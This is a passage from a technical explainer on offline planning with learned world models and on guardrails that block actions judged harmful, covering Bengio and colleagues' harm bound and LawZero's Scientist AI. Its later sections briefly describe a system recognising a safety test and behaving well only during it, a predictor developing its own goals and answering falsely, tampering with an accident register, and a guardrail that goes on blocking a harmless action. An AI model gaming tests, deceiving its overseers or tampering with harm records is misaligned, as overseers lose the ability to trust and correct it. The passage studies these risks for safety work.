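The middle step holds because $\hat{a}$ has the highest penalised score, and the other two steps follow from the size of the penalties. The agent therefore loses at most $2\Gamma(b)$ by not choosing $b$. Without penalties, the corresponding limit is $\Gamma(b) + \Gamma(\hat{a})$, which can be very large because a planner tends to choose actions that have little data.

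If 800 of 1,000 parcels sent through corridor A arrived, three standard errors of the arrival rate come to 0.038. If A's penalty is 0.038, the corridor the robot chooses is at most 0.076 worse than A, as long as the other corridors' penalties are large enough to cover the model's errors. This holds however many other corridors there are and however wrong the model is about them. For a corridor with no recorded trips, only a penalty that lowers its score to 0 is sure to be large enough.

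Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang extended the argument to decisions over many steps in 2021. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works back. At each step $h$, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state from the log, subtracts the penalty $\Gamma_h$, and picks the action with the highest result. If the penalties cover the estimation errors with high probability, then with the same probability

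$$V^{*}(s_1) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(s_1) \;\le\; 2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that the algorithm finds, and the average is over the situations and actions that arise when the best policy $\pi^*$ runs in the real environment. If that policy takes 20 steps and the penalty at each is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.4. This holds even if the log contains nothing about any other route. A pessimistic agent therefore needs good data on only one good plan, while an agent that trusts its model needs accurate predictions for every plan it might choose. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so a log of competent but suboptimal behaviour still guarantees a result nearly as good as that behaviour.

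The penalty also removes most of the bias towards poorly covered actions. In the earlier example of 100 equally good actions, an ordinary planner chooses one of the 10 poorly covered actions more than 99 per cent of the time. A planner that subtracts three standard errors from each estimate chooses one of them about 2 per cent of the time.

### Penalties for learned models

A robot can calculate standard errors if it counts its trips, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it needs another way to measure how sparse its data is. Two methods from 2020 derive this measure from the world model.

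MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts the penalty from the reward that the model predicts:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

MOPO subtracts a penalty $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each reward, where $u(s,a)$ should be at least as large as the model's error in predicting where action $a$ leads from state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The agent trains its policy on trajectories simulated by the model, using these reduced rewards. If $u$ does bound the error, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward in the real environment as any other policy would, minus twice the penalties that the other policy would collect. In practice, MOPO trains several networks that each predict the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, and it uses the largest of these uncertainties as $u$.

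MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, trains several networks and counts an action in a given situation as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the imagined environment, every unknown action ends the episode with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to stay where the networks' predictions are similar.

Both guarantees depend on the penalty being large wherever the model is wrong. But where there is no data, the penalty is an unchecked estimate of the error. Suppose five networks trained only on trips through corridor A all extrapolate in the same way and predict that 80 per cent of parcels sent through B will be delivered. Because they agree almost perfectly, the penalty for B is close to zero, even if B is blocked. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues make this objection to uncertainty penalties in general, because generative models can be confident far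 from their training data.

Even a correct penalty can make a planner reject the best action. If one of the 10 poorly covered actions is worth 0.3 more than all the others, a planner that subtracts three standard errors still passes it over about 86 per cent of the time, and will keep doing so unless someone adds new data. The illustration in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* shows the same problem. The true value keeps rising outside the data, so the unrecorded actions whose estimated values the method lowers are the best ones.

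### A certificate for a planner

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues propose CURE, a method that measures coverage from the recorded actions instead of the model's confidence, then checks whether the log can support the planner's decisions. In their setting, a planner sees a scene $x$, chooses one action from a fixed set, and receives a utility that depends on the resulting video. The world model generates videos for each action, and these videos give a predicted utility $\hat{u}(x,a)$.

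Their main planner already stays fairly close to the behaviour policy. It chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \hat{\pi}_b(a \mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat{u}(x,a)/\beta\big),$$

where $\hat{\pi}_b$ is an estimate of the behaviour policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly the planner favours recorded actions. Suppose the robot took B on 1 per cent of its trips, and its model predicts 0.9 for B and 0.8 for A. With $\beta = 0.02$ the planner takes B about 60 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$ only 7 per cent.

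CURE starts from a bound on the planner's regret. The regret is the average difference in true utility between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the planner's policy $\pi$. Split each true utility into the model's prediction and the model's error. The predictions contribute the amount by which the model rates the best policy above the planner. For the errors, define the weight $\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_b(a \mid x)$, the same ratio that importance weighting uses. The contribution of the errors is then an average over recorded clips of the error times $\alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi$, and such an average cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. This gives

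$$\text{Regret}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{u}(x, a^*) - \hat{u}_\pi(x)\right].$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the model's error after removing any part that is the same for every action, since a shared error doesn't affect the choice. The other factor is a distance between two policies, measured in coverage, which is large when they differ on actions that are rare in the log. Suppose one policy always takes A and another always takes B. If the logged trips are split evenly between A and B, the distance is 2. If only 1 per cent went through B, it is about 10, so the same model error could do five times as much harm.

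Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action $b$ instead:

$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{u}_\pi(x) - \hat{u}(x,b)\right] - \hat{\varepsilon}\,\|\hat{\alpha}_b - \hat{\alpha}_\pi\|$$

This is the planner's predicted advantage over always taking $b$, minus an allowance for model error and thin coverage. If it is above $-\tau$ for every action, CURE certifies the model, meaning that no fixed action should beat the planner by more than the tolerance $\tau$. Suppose the robot's planner always takes A, the model predicts a value 0.2 higher for A than for B, and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is 0.03. If the log is split evenly between A and B, the certificate for B is $0.2 - 0.06 = 0.14$. If only 1 per cent of trips go through B, the model's predictions are the same but the certificate is about $-0.10$, so the log is not enough to rule out that B is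 better.

The certificate requires that the log record everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. The operator who took the ramp only on dry days would violate this condition, and CURE could then certify a bad decision. The certificate also depends on estimates of the behaviour policy and of the model's error. CURE measures that error on held-out clips from the same source, so the estimate for a rare action rests on very few clips. Since CURE tests the planner against fixed actions, a certified planner may still do worse than a policy that varies its action by scene. A second version of the certificate applies to a single scene, but it compares the planner only with actions that have enough coverage, so it cannot rule out a better action that the log lacks. The theory covers one choice per clip, not a sequence of decisions.

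### Reweighting, sampling or collecting

When certification fails, the parts of the formula indicate what to do. CURE trains three versions of the world model on the same data. The first is standard, and the second gives more weight to clips of rare actions, as importance weighting does, up to a cap $M$. The third continues the second's training with extra weight on the actions the planner tends to choose. If several versions pass, CURE keeps the one with the largest margin.

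If none passes, it looks for actions with too little coverage that the model rates below the planner's choice but that the certificate cannot rule out. For each of them it calculates how many clips are missing:

$$\text{shortfall} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{n}{K M} - n_b\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clips, $K$ is the number of actions, and $n_b$ is the number of clips expected to show action $b$, given how often the behaviour policy takes it in such scenes. With 10,000 clips, 20 actions and a cap of 10, each action should make up at least 0.5 per cent of the data, or 50 clips. If the log contains only 10 clips of an action, that action is 40 short. CURE then collects new clips in proportion to these shortfalls by executing the actions. This has the same risks as any other exploration when a mistake could be permanent.

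Even with a certified model, the predicted utilities of some actions may be too close to separate. If those actions all have enough coverage, CURE generates more videos for each and considers more candidates. This reduces only noise, because every extra video contains the model's mistakes.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues tested these rules on a ball kicked through a gust of wind, a simulated robot arm, and a robot pushing blocks across a table. They controlled coverage by having the behaviour policy depart from its usual action in 25, 5 or 0.5 per cent of clips. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

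In the simulated block-pushing task, the certificate passed 22 per cent of decisions, which had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share of decisions by video quality picked worse ones, with an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others. Across all models and coverage levels, the certificate had a rank correlation of −0.67 with regret. Within any single model it was −0.40, so part of the overall correlation reflects differences between models. The certificate is also strict, passing only 37 per cent of decisions even at the highest level of coverage and 4 per cent at the lowest.

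As the theory suggests, the choice of remedy mattered. At 5 per cent coverage, reweighting lowered regret in block pushing from 0.25 to 0.17, and extra weight on the planner's own actions lowered it to 0.14. At 0.5 per cent, all three versions failed about equally, with a regret of 0.72 to 0.73, and considering more candidates did not help. Collecting 300 new clips where coverage was missing reduced regret to 0.29. In a comparison of collection rules, collecting 300 more clips from the old behaviour policy and collecting where the model was most uncertain both gave a regret of 0.38. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions gave 0.31, close to the 0.30 from CURE's rule, because nearly every action lacked data at this level of coverage.

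These are the average regrets over four tasks. At 0.5 per cent coverage, every method in the table had the 300 new clips.

| Method | 0.5% coverage | 5% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model and planner | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Score by the worst imagined result | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE, 4 videos per action | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
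| CURE, 16 videos per action | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

CURE's regret was 10 to 25 per cent lower than that of the best pessimistic rule, which used the lower bound from ten models. That rule used four videos per action, and when CURE uses the same number, its advantage at high coverage shrinks to about 5 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Scoring by the worst result, a more cautious approach, did no better than the standard planner at any coverage level and slightly worse at the highest. One of the four tasks used real robot video, so nobody could execute the untaken actions and a separate model had to score their outcomes.

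### Separating the futures of different actions

A model can also fail to learn the difference between two actions even when its training data contains that difference. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a failure called counterfactual collapse, in which two actions lead to different results but the model's internal summaries of the two futures are nearly the same, usually because the futures look alike. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where the left and right corridors have identical walls, but one leads to the lift and the other to a dead end. A model trained to predict images can do very well while hardly distinguishing the two turns.

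Their method, Counterfactual Latent World Models, starts from one situation and imagines 64 sequences of actions over eight steps. A network turns each imagined future $i$ into a list of numbers $c_i$. Training then pulls together futures with the same outcome, the set $P(i)$, and pushes apart those with different outcomes, the set $N(i)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \in P(i)} \exp\left(\text{sim}(c_i, c_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j \in P(i)\, \cup\, N(i)} \exp\left(\text{sim}(c_i, c_j)/\tau\right)}$$

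Here $\text{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss is small when the futures most similar to $i$ have the same outcome as $i$. The method selects difficult cases for $N(i)$, such as futures that look alike but end differently, and leaves the planner unchanged.

In simulated tests, the method had a success rate of 74.6 per cent in pushing a partly hidden object and 78.9 per cent in a maze with repeating corridors, compared with 65.1 and 67.3 per cent for the best of five other world models. In a kitchen task, the share of failures in which the planner had chosen a plan with a high predicted value but a low real value fell from 18.4 to 9.7 per cent. When Zhou and Zhang left out the examples of futures that look alike but end differently, success fell to 67.5 per cent in the pushing task and 69.1 per cent in the maze, so most of the gain came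 from these examples.

The outcome labels used in training came from the simulator's hidden state, such as the position of an object that the camera could not see. The method therefore adds information about alternative actions that is not in a log of camera images, much as Pandya's simulated alternatives did. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that none of the competing models received the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the training method and how much from the extra information. Labels for a real robot would have to come from object trackers, touch sensors or people.

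They also propose a test for models trained in other ways. It measures how often two futures with different outcomes lie further apart in the model than two with the same outcome. Across the five other models, this score correlated with success at 0.94 in the pushing task and 0.95 in the maze. Five models is a small sample, and the test also requires outcome labels.

### Replaying an event with another action

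A recorded result also contains information about the hidden conditions on that occasion. If a crosswind pushed the robot to the right on the outdoor ramp, an agent can use the logged final position to predict where another steering command would have taken the robot in the same wind. This prediction is counterfactual in the strict sense, and making it from the log requires an assumption about how the same wind acts under different commands.

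*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Suppose action $a$ in situation $s$ led to the outcome $y$. To predict the outcome of another action $a'$, the method adds to $y$ the difference that an ordinary world model $\mu$ predicts between the two actions:

$$\hat{y} = y + \big[\mu(s,a') - \mu(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the model predicts that the robot will end in the middle of the ramp if it steers straight and 1 metre to the right of the middle if it turns slightly. The robot steers straight and ends 0.4 metres to the right. The method treats the 0.4 metres as the effect of the wind and predicts that the robot would have ended 1.4 metres to the right if it had turned. The method needs no further training and no estimate of the wind itself.

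If the average predictions are correct, the method is exact when switching actions changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the disturbance. Otherwise, its squared error is the variance of that change. The method is better than ignoring the observed outcome if the ratio of this error to the variance of the outcome under the alternative action is below 1, and worse if the ratio is above 1. For separate, smoothly acting forces, the ratio shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving a short step cuts it to about a quarter. The paper proves that no method using the same information can improve on this rate in the worst case.

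The experiments used images from simulators, with disturbances such as a constant offset in a motor command. On four simulators, the ordinary world model explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variation in what would have happened under another action, and the replay explained 86 to 96 per cent. A predictor with the true simulator but no access to the observed outcome explained about half. In a related test, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a goal during the event just observed. It succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of cases with the replay, 9 to 25 per cent with the ordinary model, and 14 to 23 per cent with the true simulator but no access to the observed outcome.

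The inferred disturbance fails to transfer when its effect depends on the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80 per cent of every command. The model, trained on motors that are normal on average, predicts that a command of +1 will move the robot forward 1 metre, but the robot moves only 0.8 metres. The replay then adds the same difference, −0.2 metres, to its prediction for a command of −1. It predicts −1.2 metres when the true result is −0.8, an error of 0.4 metres. Without the correction, the prediction would have been −1, an error of 0.2 metres. In the simulators, faults of this kind gave a ratio of about 2 at every time step the study tried.

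Contact causes a similar failure, because a gust may determine whether the robot touches a wall under one command but make no difference under another. In Push-T, the replay predicted the block's velocity less accurately than using no correction, even when the simulator supplied exact average predictions. The disturbance must also be similar in the two places the actions lead to. For a simulated boat in a current, the ratio was close to zero when the current varied over hundreds of boat lengths and 0.49 when it varied over just over one boat length.

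A log can sometimes reveal a worn motor, because outcomes then vary more under larger commands, but it cannot confirm that a disturbance acts independently of the action. *Counterfactual World Models* therefore relies on knowledge of the machine, a simulator or repeated trials under the same disturbance to confirm this. The agent can use a disturbance to plan its next action only if the disturbance lasts. Over three consecutive steps, the correction raised planning success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent when the fault persisted. When a new disturbance arose at every step, the correction changed success by only −4 to +6 percentage points. When there was no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 points because it carried over only the model's own error.

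The replay still relies on the world model to predict the effect of changing the action. If the log has no trips with the alternative command, the model's error about that command carries over uncorrected into the answer. The experiments avoided this problem by drawing the recorded commands uniformly from the whole permitted range.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues recover the disturbance with a diffusion model, which they train to turn random noise into an image of the next state, given the current state and the action. To replay an event with a different action, they run the model backwards from the observed image to find the noise that would have produced it, then run it forwards from that noise with the new action.

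Their error bound shows when this works. Suppose the model's predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, given the right noise, and the backward run reproduces the observed outcome to within $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest factor by which a difference between two disturbances can matter more under one action than under another. The replay is then within

$$(1 + \Lambda)\,\varepsilon + \Lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$$

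of the true alternative outcome. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}} = 0.005$, the bound is 0.025 if disturbances matter equally under all actions, but 0.31 if $\Lambda$ is 20, as it might be near a wall. The bound also assumes that the same noise stands for the same event whichever action the model receives. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that a log cannot establish this, even for a model that gives every recorded outcome exactly the right probability, because relabelling the noise separately for each action leaves all those probabilities unchanged.

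Kim, Abbasov and colleagues can tolerate this ambiguity because they use the replays only as a baseline. Subtracting the luck that an action and its replays share makes learning less noisy if luck varies much more between events than the action's effect does. For groups of four trips, their theorem guarantees this improvement when the standard deviation of luck is nearly four times that of the action's effect.

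The method was tested on the Dinosaur Game, in which a running dinosaur jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles. When the model replayed an event with a different action, its error in predicting the obstacles was about a quarter that of an ordinary world model, which had to generate new obstacles. Agents trained with the replays hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles on average, against 7.9 per cent for agents trained with the ordinary model. The ordinary model's results had a standard deviation of 14 points over the 15 training runs, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the difference. The game also suits the method unusually well, because the obstacles appear at random whatever the dinosaur does.

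## Using a learned model to judge whether an action is safe

Engineers can also use a world model as a guardrail, which predicts the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The proposal can come from a planner, a person or another AI system. This is the hardest use of off-policy predictions because the model has the least data on the most dangerous actions, which people avoid trying.

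Careful behaviour makes data about harm even scarcer. If the delivery robot's operator always keeps it away from the open stairwell, the log contains no falls for a model to learn from. Even for familiar actions, ruling out rare harms takes a lot of data. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 trips through corridor A without an accident. If the true accident rate were 3 in 1,000 trips, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no accidents.

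A pessimistic planner can stay with plans that the logged data covers well, but a guardrail has to judge whatever another system proposes. If that system searches many candidates, it will tend to find ones whose harm the guardrail underestimates, just as a planner finds actions whose value its model overestimates.

### Why an average can understate harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail can avoid underestimating harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is true.

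Suppose nine out of ten such theories give a 0.001 probability of an accident on a trip through corridor B. In the tenth, the floor is rotten and the probability is 0.9. The average is 0.091, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 allows the trip. If the floor really is rotten, that average is too low by a factor of about ten.

The average of the ten predictions, about 9 per cent, is the share of trips that would end in an accident over many decisions like this one, if each theory were true equally often. The risk in the building the robot is in may be higher than that, but it is no higher than the highest of the ten predictions, because one of the ten comes from the true theory.

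A guardrail that listened to every conceivable theory would block everything, since some theory predicts disaster from any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore consider only theories that the posterior makes plausible. They rank the theories by posterior weight, most probable first. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it:

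$$P(i_n \mid Z_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid Z_{1:t})$$

Here $i_n$ is the theory in place $n$ and $Z_{1:t}$ is the data up to step $t$. The guardrail's estimate is the highest harm probability that any theory in the set predicts.

Suppose five theories have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and put the probability of harm from some action at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90 respectively. The choice of $\alpha$ then has a large effect:

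| $\alpha$ | Theories in the set | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.90 |

The weighted average of the five predictions is 0.041. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the estimate meant to be cautious is lower than this average, because the set contains only the theory with the most weight.

### The bound and what it assumes

The estimate is an upper limit on the true probability of harm as long as the true theory is in the set. Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior weight of the true theory and $\delta$ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action $x$,

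$$P(H=1 \mid x, \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(H=1 \mid x, i),$$

where $H=1$ means that harm occurs.

The proof follows the true theory's weight over time. Misleading evidence can lower this weight, but one divided by the weight never rises on average. The chance that a positive quantity with this property ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price. If a share had more than a 5 per cent chance of rising twentyfold at some point, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, which is enough to keep the theory in the set.

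The condition on $\alpha$ matters because the effect of misleading evidence can be permanent. In one of the paper's examples, adapted to the robot, two theories start with a weight of 0.5 each. The true theory is that workers are repairing the floor of corridor B, and the other is that the floor is sound. On the first morning, the robot sees a light at the entrance to B. The light is always on if the floor is sound, but has only a 5 per cent chance of being on during repairs, so the true theory's weight drops to 0.048. If both theories make the same predictions about everything the robot observes afterwards, the weight stays there. A guardrail with $\alpha = 0.1$ excludes the true theory and lets the robot into B. With $\alpha = 0.02$, which meets the condition for $\delta = 0.05$, the guardrail still includes it.

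The bound also requires a countable set of theories that includes the true one, exact posterior probabilities, and a definition of harm to which every theory can assign a probability. It does not require independent samples, so it covers an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. For independent samples, a simpler rule uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. That theory's prediction is also an upper limit once there is enough data. But this rule assumes that no two theories assign the same probabilities to the data, which excludes theories that differ only about an action missing from the log.

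A designer doesn't know $P(i^*)$, so they can't tell whether $\alpha$ is small enough. If the prior halves a theory's weight for every bit of its description, and the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior weight is about $10^{-30}$. For $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$, and a set that wide could contain many alarming theories.

### Levers that explode

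Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten visible features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features add to the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of positions where both its features and the list have a 1, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at first.

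An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but ends early if a single reward exceeds a limit $E$ and the machine explodes. This limit is close to the best lever's average reward. A lever whose average equals $E$ explodes on half its pulls, and one whose average is 2 lower explodes on about 2 per cent. The most rewarding levers are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

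Each guardrail blocks a pull if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold $C$. These were the results over 10,000 episodes:

| Estimate used by the guardrail | Deaths | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost none at low $C$, many at $C = 0.1$ | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | None at low $C$, frequent at higher $C$ | Generally lower than with the true theory |
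| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost every pull |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce them |
| Highest product of weight and harm | Few | Low |

With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the plausible set did about as well as the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. There were many deaths at $C = 0.1$, even with the true theory, because the risk accumulates over repeated pulls. If each pull has a 10 per cent risk of an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93 per cent.

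In a separate test, the agent pulled levers at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, to measure how often the plausible set overestimated the risk. This happened much more often than the bound requires. But for levers with a true risk of 0.5, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk, so the good overall figure came from the less dangerous levers. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the bound guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001.

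The levers in the game share features, so pulling one gives evidence about the others. This also makes the guardrail's task easier, and it means the game does not test what happens when the data has no bearing on an action.

### A harmless corridor blocked forever

The bound prevents estimates that are too low but allows ones that are far too high. If the agent does not take an action, it may never get the evidence that would lower an overestimate for that action.

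Suppose the robot has only used corridor A, and two theories fit its log equally well. In one, corridor B's floor is sound, and a trip there has a 0.001 chance of causing harm. In the other, the floor is rotten and the chance is 0.9. The rotten-floor theory has a weight of only 0.02, but with $\alpha = 0.01$ it belongs to the plausible set, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 0.9 and blocks the trip.

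The floor is actually sound, but trips through A don't change the relative weights of the two theories. The rotten-floor theory therefore keeps its 2 per cent, and the guardrail still blocks B after a million trips. The bound holds throughout, since 0.001 is less than 0.9. The trap in the dogmatic prior lasts for the same reason, but a theory needed most of the weight to control the agent there, while it needs only a little more than $\alpha$ to control this guardrail.

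A single safe trip through B would end the deadlock. Such a trip is about a tenth as likely if the floor is rotten, so the weight of the rotten-floor theory would fall to 0.2 per cent and the theory would leave the set. A guardrail that used the average would have allowed the trip at any threshold above 0.019. But given the same log, it would also have allowed the trip if the floor had been rotten and the robot had faced a 90 per cent chance of an accident.

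More data about A can even cause the block. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 0.001 and its rotten-floor twin with 0.00002, and the rest of the weight is on more probable theories that are wrong about A. With $\alpha = 0.00004$, which is small enough for the bound at $\delta = 0.05$, the twin starts outside the set. As trips through A eliminate the other theories, the true theory's weight rises to 98 per cent and the twin's to 2 per cent, which brings the twin into the set.

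Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They acknowledge that simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data there is, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. That would help with the actions the mentor takes.

Keeping untested theories can also be useful. Suppose one theory defines harm as an actual accident and another defines it as an entry in the accident register. The two agree as long as the register works, so the data favours neither, as with the two models of BoMAI's reward. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both remain in the plausible set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the register as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any data distinguishes the theories. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the wrong theory, because the data comes from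 the register.

### When no theory is true

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the bound, focuses on the requirement that the set of hypotheses include the true theory. If it doesn't, the bound guarantees nothing, even if the set includes a nearly correct theory. Confirming that the true theory is included would require checking that the guardrail's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The note does not present this as a refutation. It credits Bengio and his co-authors with stating the condition openly, and considers robustness to a missing true theory a hard but tractable mathematical problem.

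An example from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues shows how a posterior can behave when none of the theories considered is true. Suppose half of the parcels sent down a corridor arrive, but the only theories are that 60 per cent arrive and that 40 per cent arrive. Chance runs of successes and failures make the posterior swing between the two theories forever, and the probability of each comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

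In less symmetrical cases with independent data, the posterior concentrates on whichever theory best fits the log. If none of the guardrail's theories allows for a rotten floor, the guardrail will let the robot into B with complete confidence, however much data it has about A.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

If a guardrail wrongly permits a trip, the robot may have an accident, and the engineers will find out. If it wrongly blocks a trip, nothing happens, just as when a block is right, so the engineers can't tell from the outcome that the block was wrong. Banks have the same problem because they learn whether borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

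Suppose a guardrail screens 1,000 proposed trips. It blocks the 100 trips with a predicted risk above 0.1 and permits the other 900, of which 9 end in an accident. The engineers know that 1 per cent of the permitted trips ended in an accident, but the blocked trips never took place, so anywhere from 0 to 100 of them might have ended in one.

After the accidents, the engineers check their records and find that a threshold of 0.05 would have blocked another 200 trips, including 7 of the 9 that went wrong. They decide that preventing 7 accidents is worth losing 193 harmless trips, so they lower the threshold and stop receiving data about trips with a predicted risk between 0.05 and 0.1. If a broken lamp caused most of those accidents and is later replaced, nearly all of these trips may become safe, but the log will contain no evidence of the change. Engineers can use existing data to decide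 whether to lower a threshold, but to decide whether to raise it, they need data from trips that the guardrail blocks.

The guardrail blocks every trip with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, so the permitted trips don't show whether that prediction is right. The guardrail may still look accurate throughout, because permitted trips with a predicted risk of 3 per cent may go wrong 3 per cent of the time.

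One remedy is to let a random sample of blocked actions through. If the guardrail releases one blocked trip in 20, each released trip can stand for 20, as in importance weighting. But this is a form of exploration, and it is unacceptable if the action could do permanent damage. A supervisor could instead release only the trips that look safe to her. The results would then overstate the safety of the trips that stay blocked, because what she saw affects both her decision and the outcome but isn't in the data. Adding blocked trips to the training data as examples of harm would be even worse, since the model would become more confident in its predictions without any new evidence.

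It can also take a while to notice that an action was wrongly permitted. An action with a 1 per cent risk of harm has about a 90 per cent chance of going well ten times in a row, and some harms take years to appear.

### Rehearsing danger in a world model

Developers can also test a policy inside a video world model before running it on a real robot. The world model generates a camera image, the policy chooses an action, and the model generates the next image. A simulated fall does no damage, so developers can test the policy at the top of a staircase as often as they like.

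But such a test relies on the model's predictions for actions that are missing from real logs. A model trained on clips without any falls might show the robot rolling past the top step as if the floor continued, and the policy would pass the test. Generating realistic video does not prevent this error, as the earlier example of the robot arm showed.

Developers can check the model's predictions only against real trials they are willing to run. Suppose the model predicts that a delivery robot will fall in 0.1 per cent of runs, and 300 real runs end without a fall. This result agrees with the prediction but hardly rules out a true rate ten times as high. If no trial includes stairs, the trials provide no evidence about falls on stairs. A model could therefore rank ten policies correctly by how many parcels they deliver and still be wrong about which is dangerous.

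A danger that appears in the model is more informative than the absence of one, because developers can investigate it by other means, such as a physics simulator or a trial with a safety barrier. Bengio makes a similar point about safety tests in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. A test that detects bad behaviour gives developers something to act on, but a system that passes may still be dangerous in conditions the test did not include, or may recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. He therefore wants a guardrail that assesses each action when it comes up.

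### A predictor with no stake in its answers

A practical guardrail would have to approximate the posterior with a trained network. A sufficiently capable network might develop goals of its own and give false answers to further them. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director, is developing a predictor called Scientist AI that should avoid this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety case for it.

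Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data separates facts from claims. If a visitor writes that corridor B is safe, the data includes the fact that the visitor wrote this, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. Training moves the predictor towards the posterior for a fixed dataset and never rewards it for the effects of its answers on people or events. If it were rewarded for those effects, it might learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. Any later observations of these effects can be used only in a new dataset for a later training run.

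This rule removes an incentive to influence the world, but it also delays correction of the predictor's errors. If the predictor wrongly approves a trip through B, it cannot learn from the accident until the next training run. If it wrongly blocks the trip, the trip never happens, so there is no result to add to any dataset.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI compares the probability of harm with and without a proposed output. Let $c$ be the context, and let $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the logarithm of the odds. The system withholds the output if

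$$\text{logit}\,Q\big(H \mid c, do(\text{release})\big) - \text{logit}\,Q\big(H \mid c, do(\text{withhold})\big)$$

reaches a set threshold, where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. To judge an action, it needs a safe default for comparison. In the example of the rotten floor, the average risk is 0.019 for corridor B, and suppose it is 0.001 for staying in A. The difference is then about 3, which means that the odds of harm are about 19 times higher. A threshold of 1 would block the trip, and a threshold of 4 would allow it. The predictor's target is the posterior average, so this guardrail depends on a low threshold for its caution, and does not search for the most cautious plausible theory.

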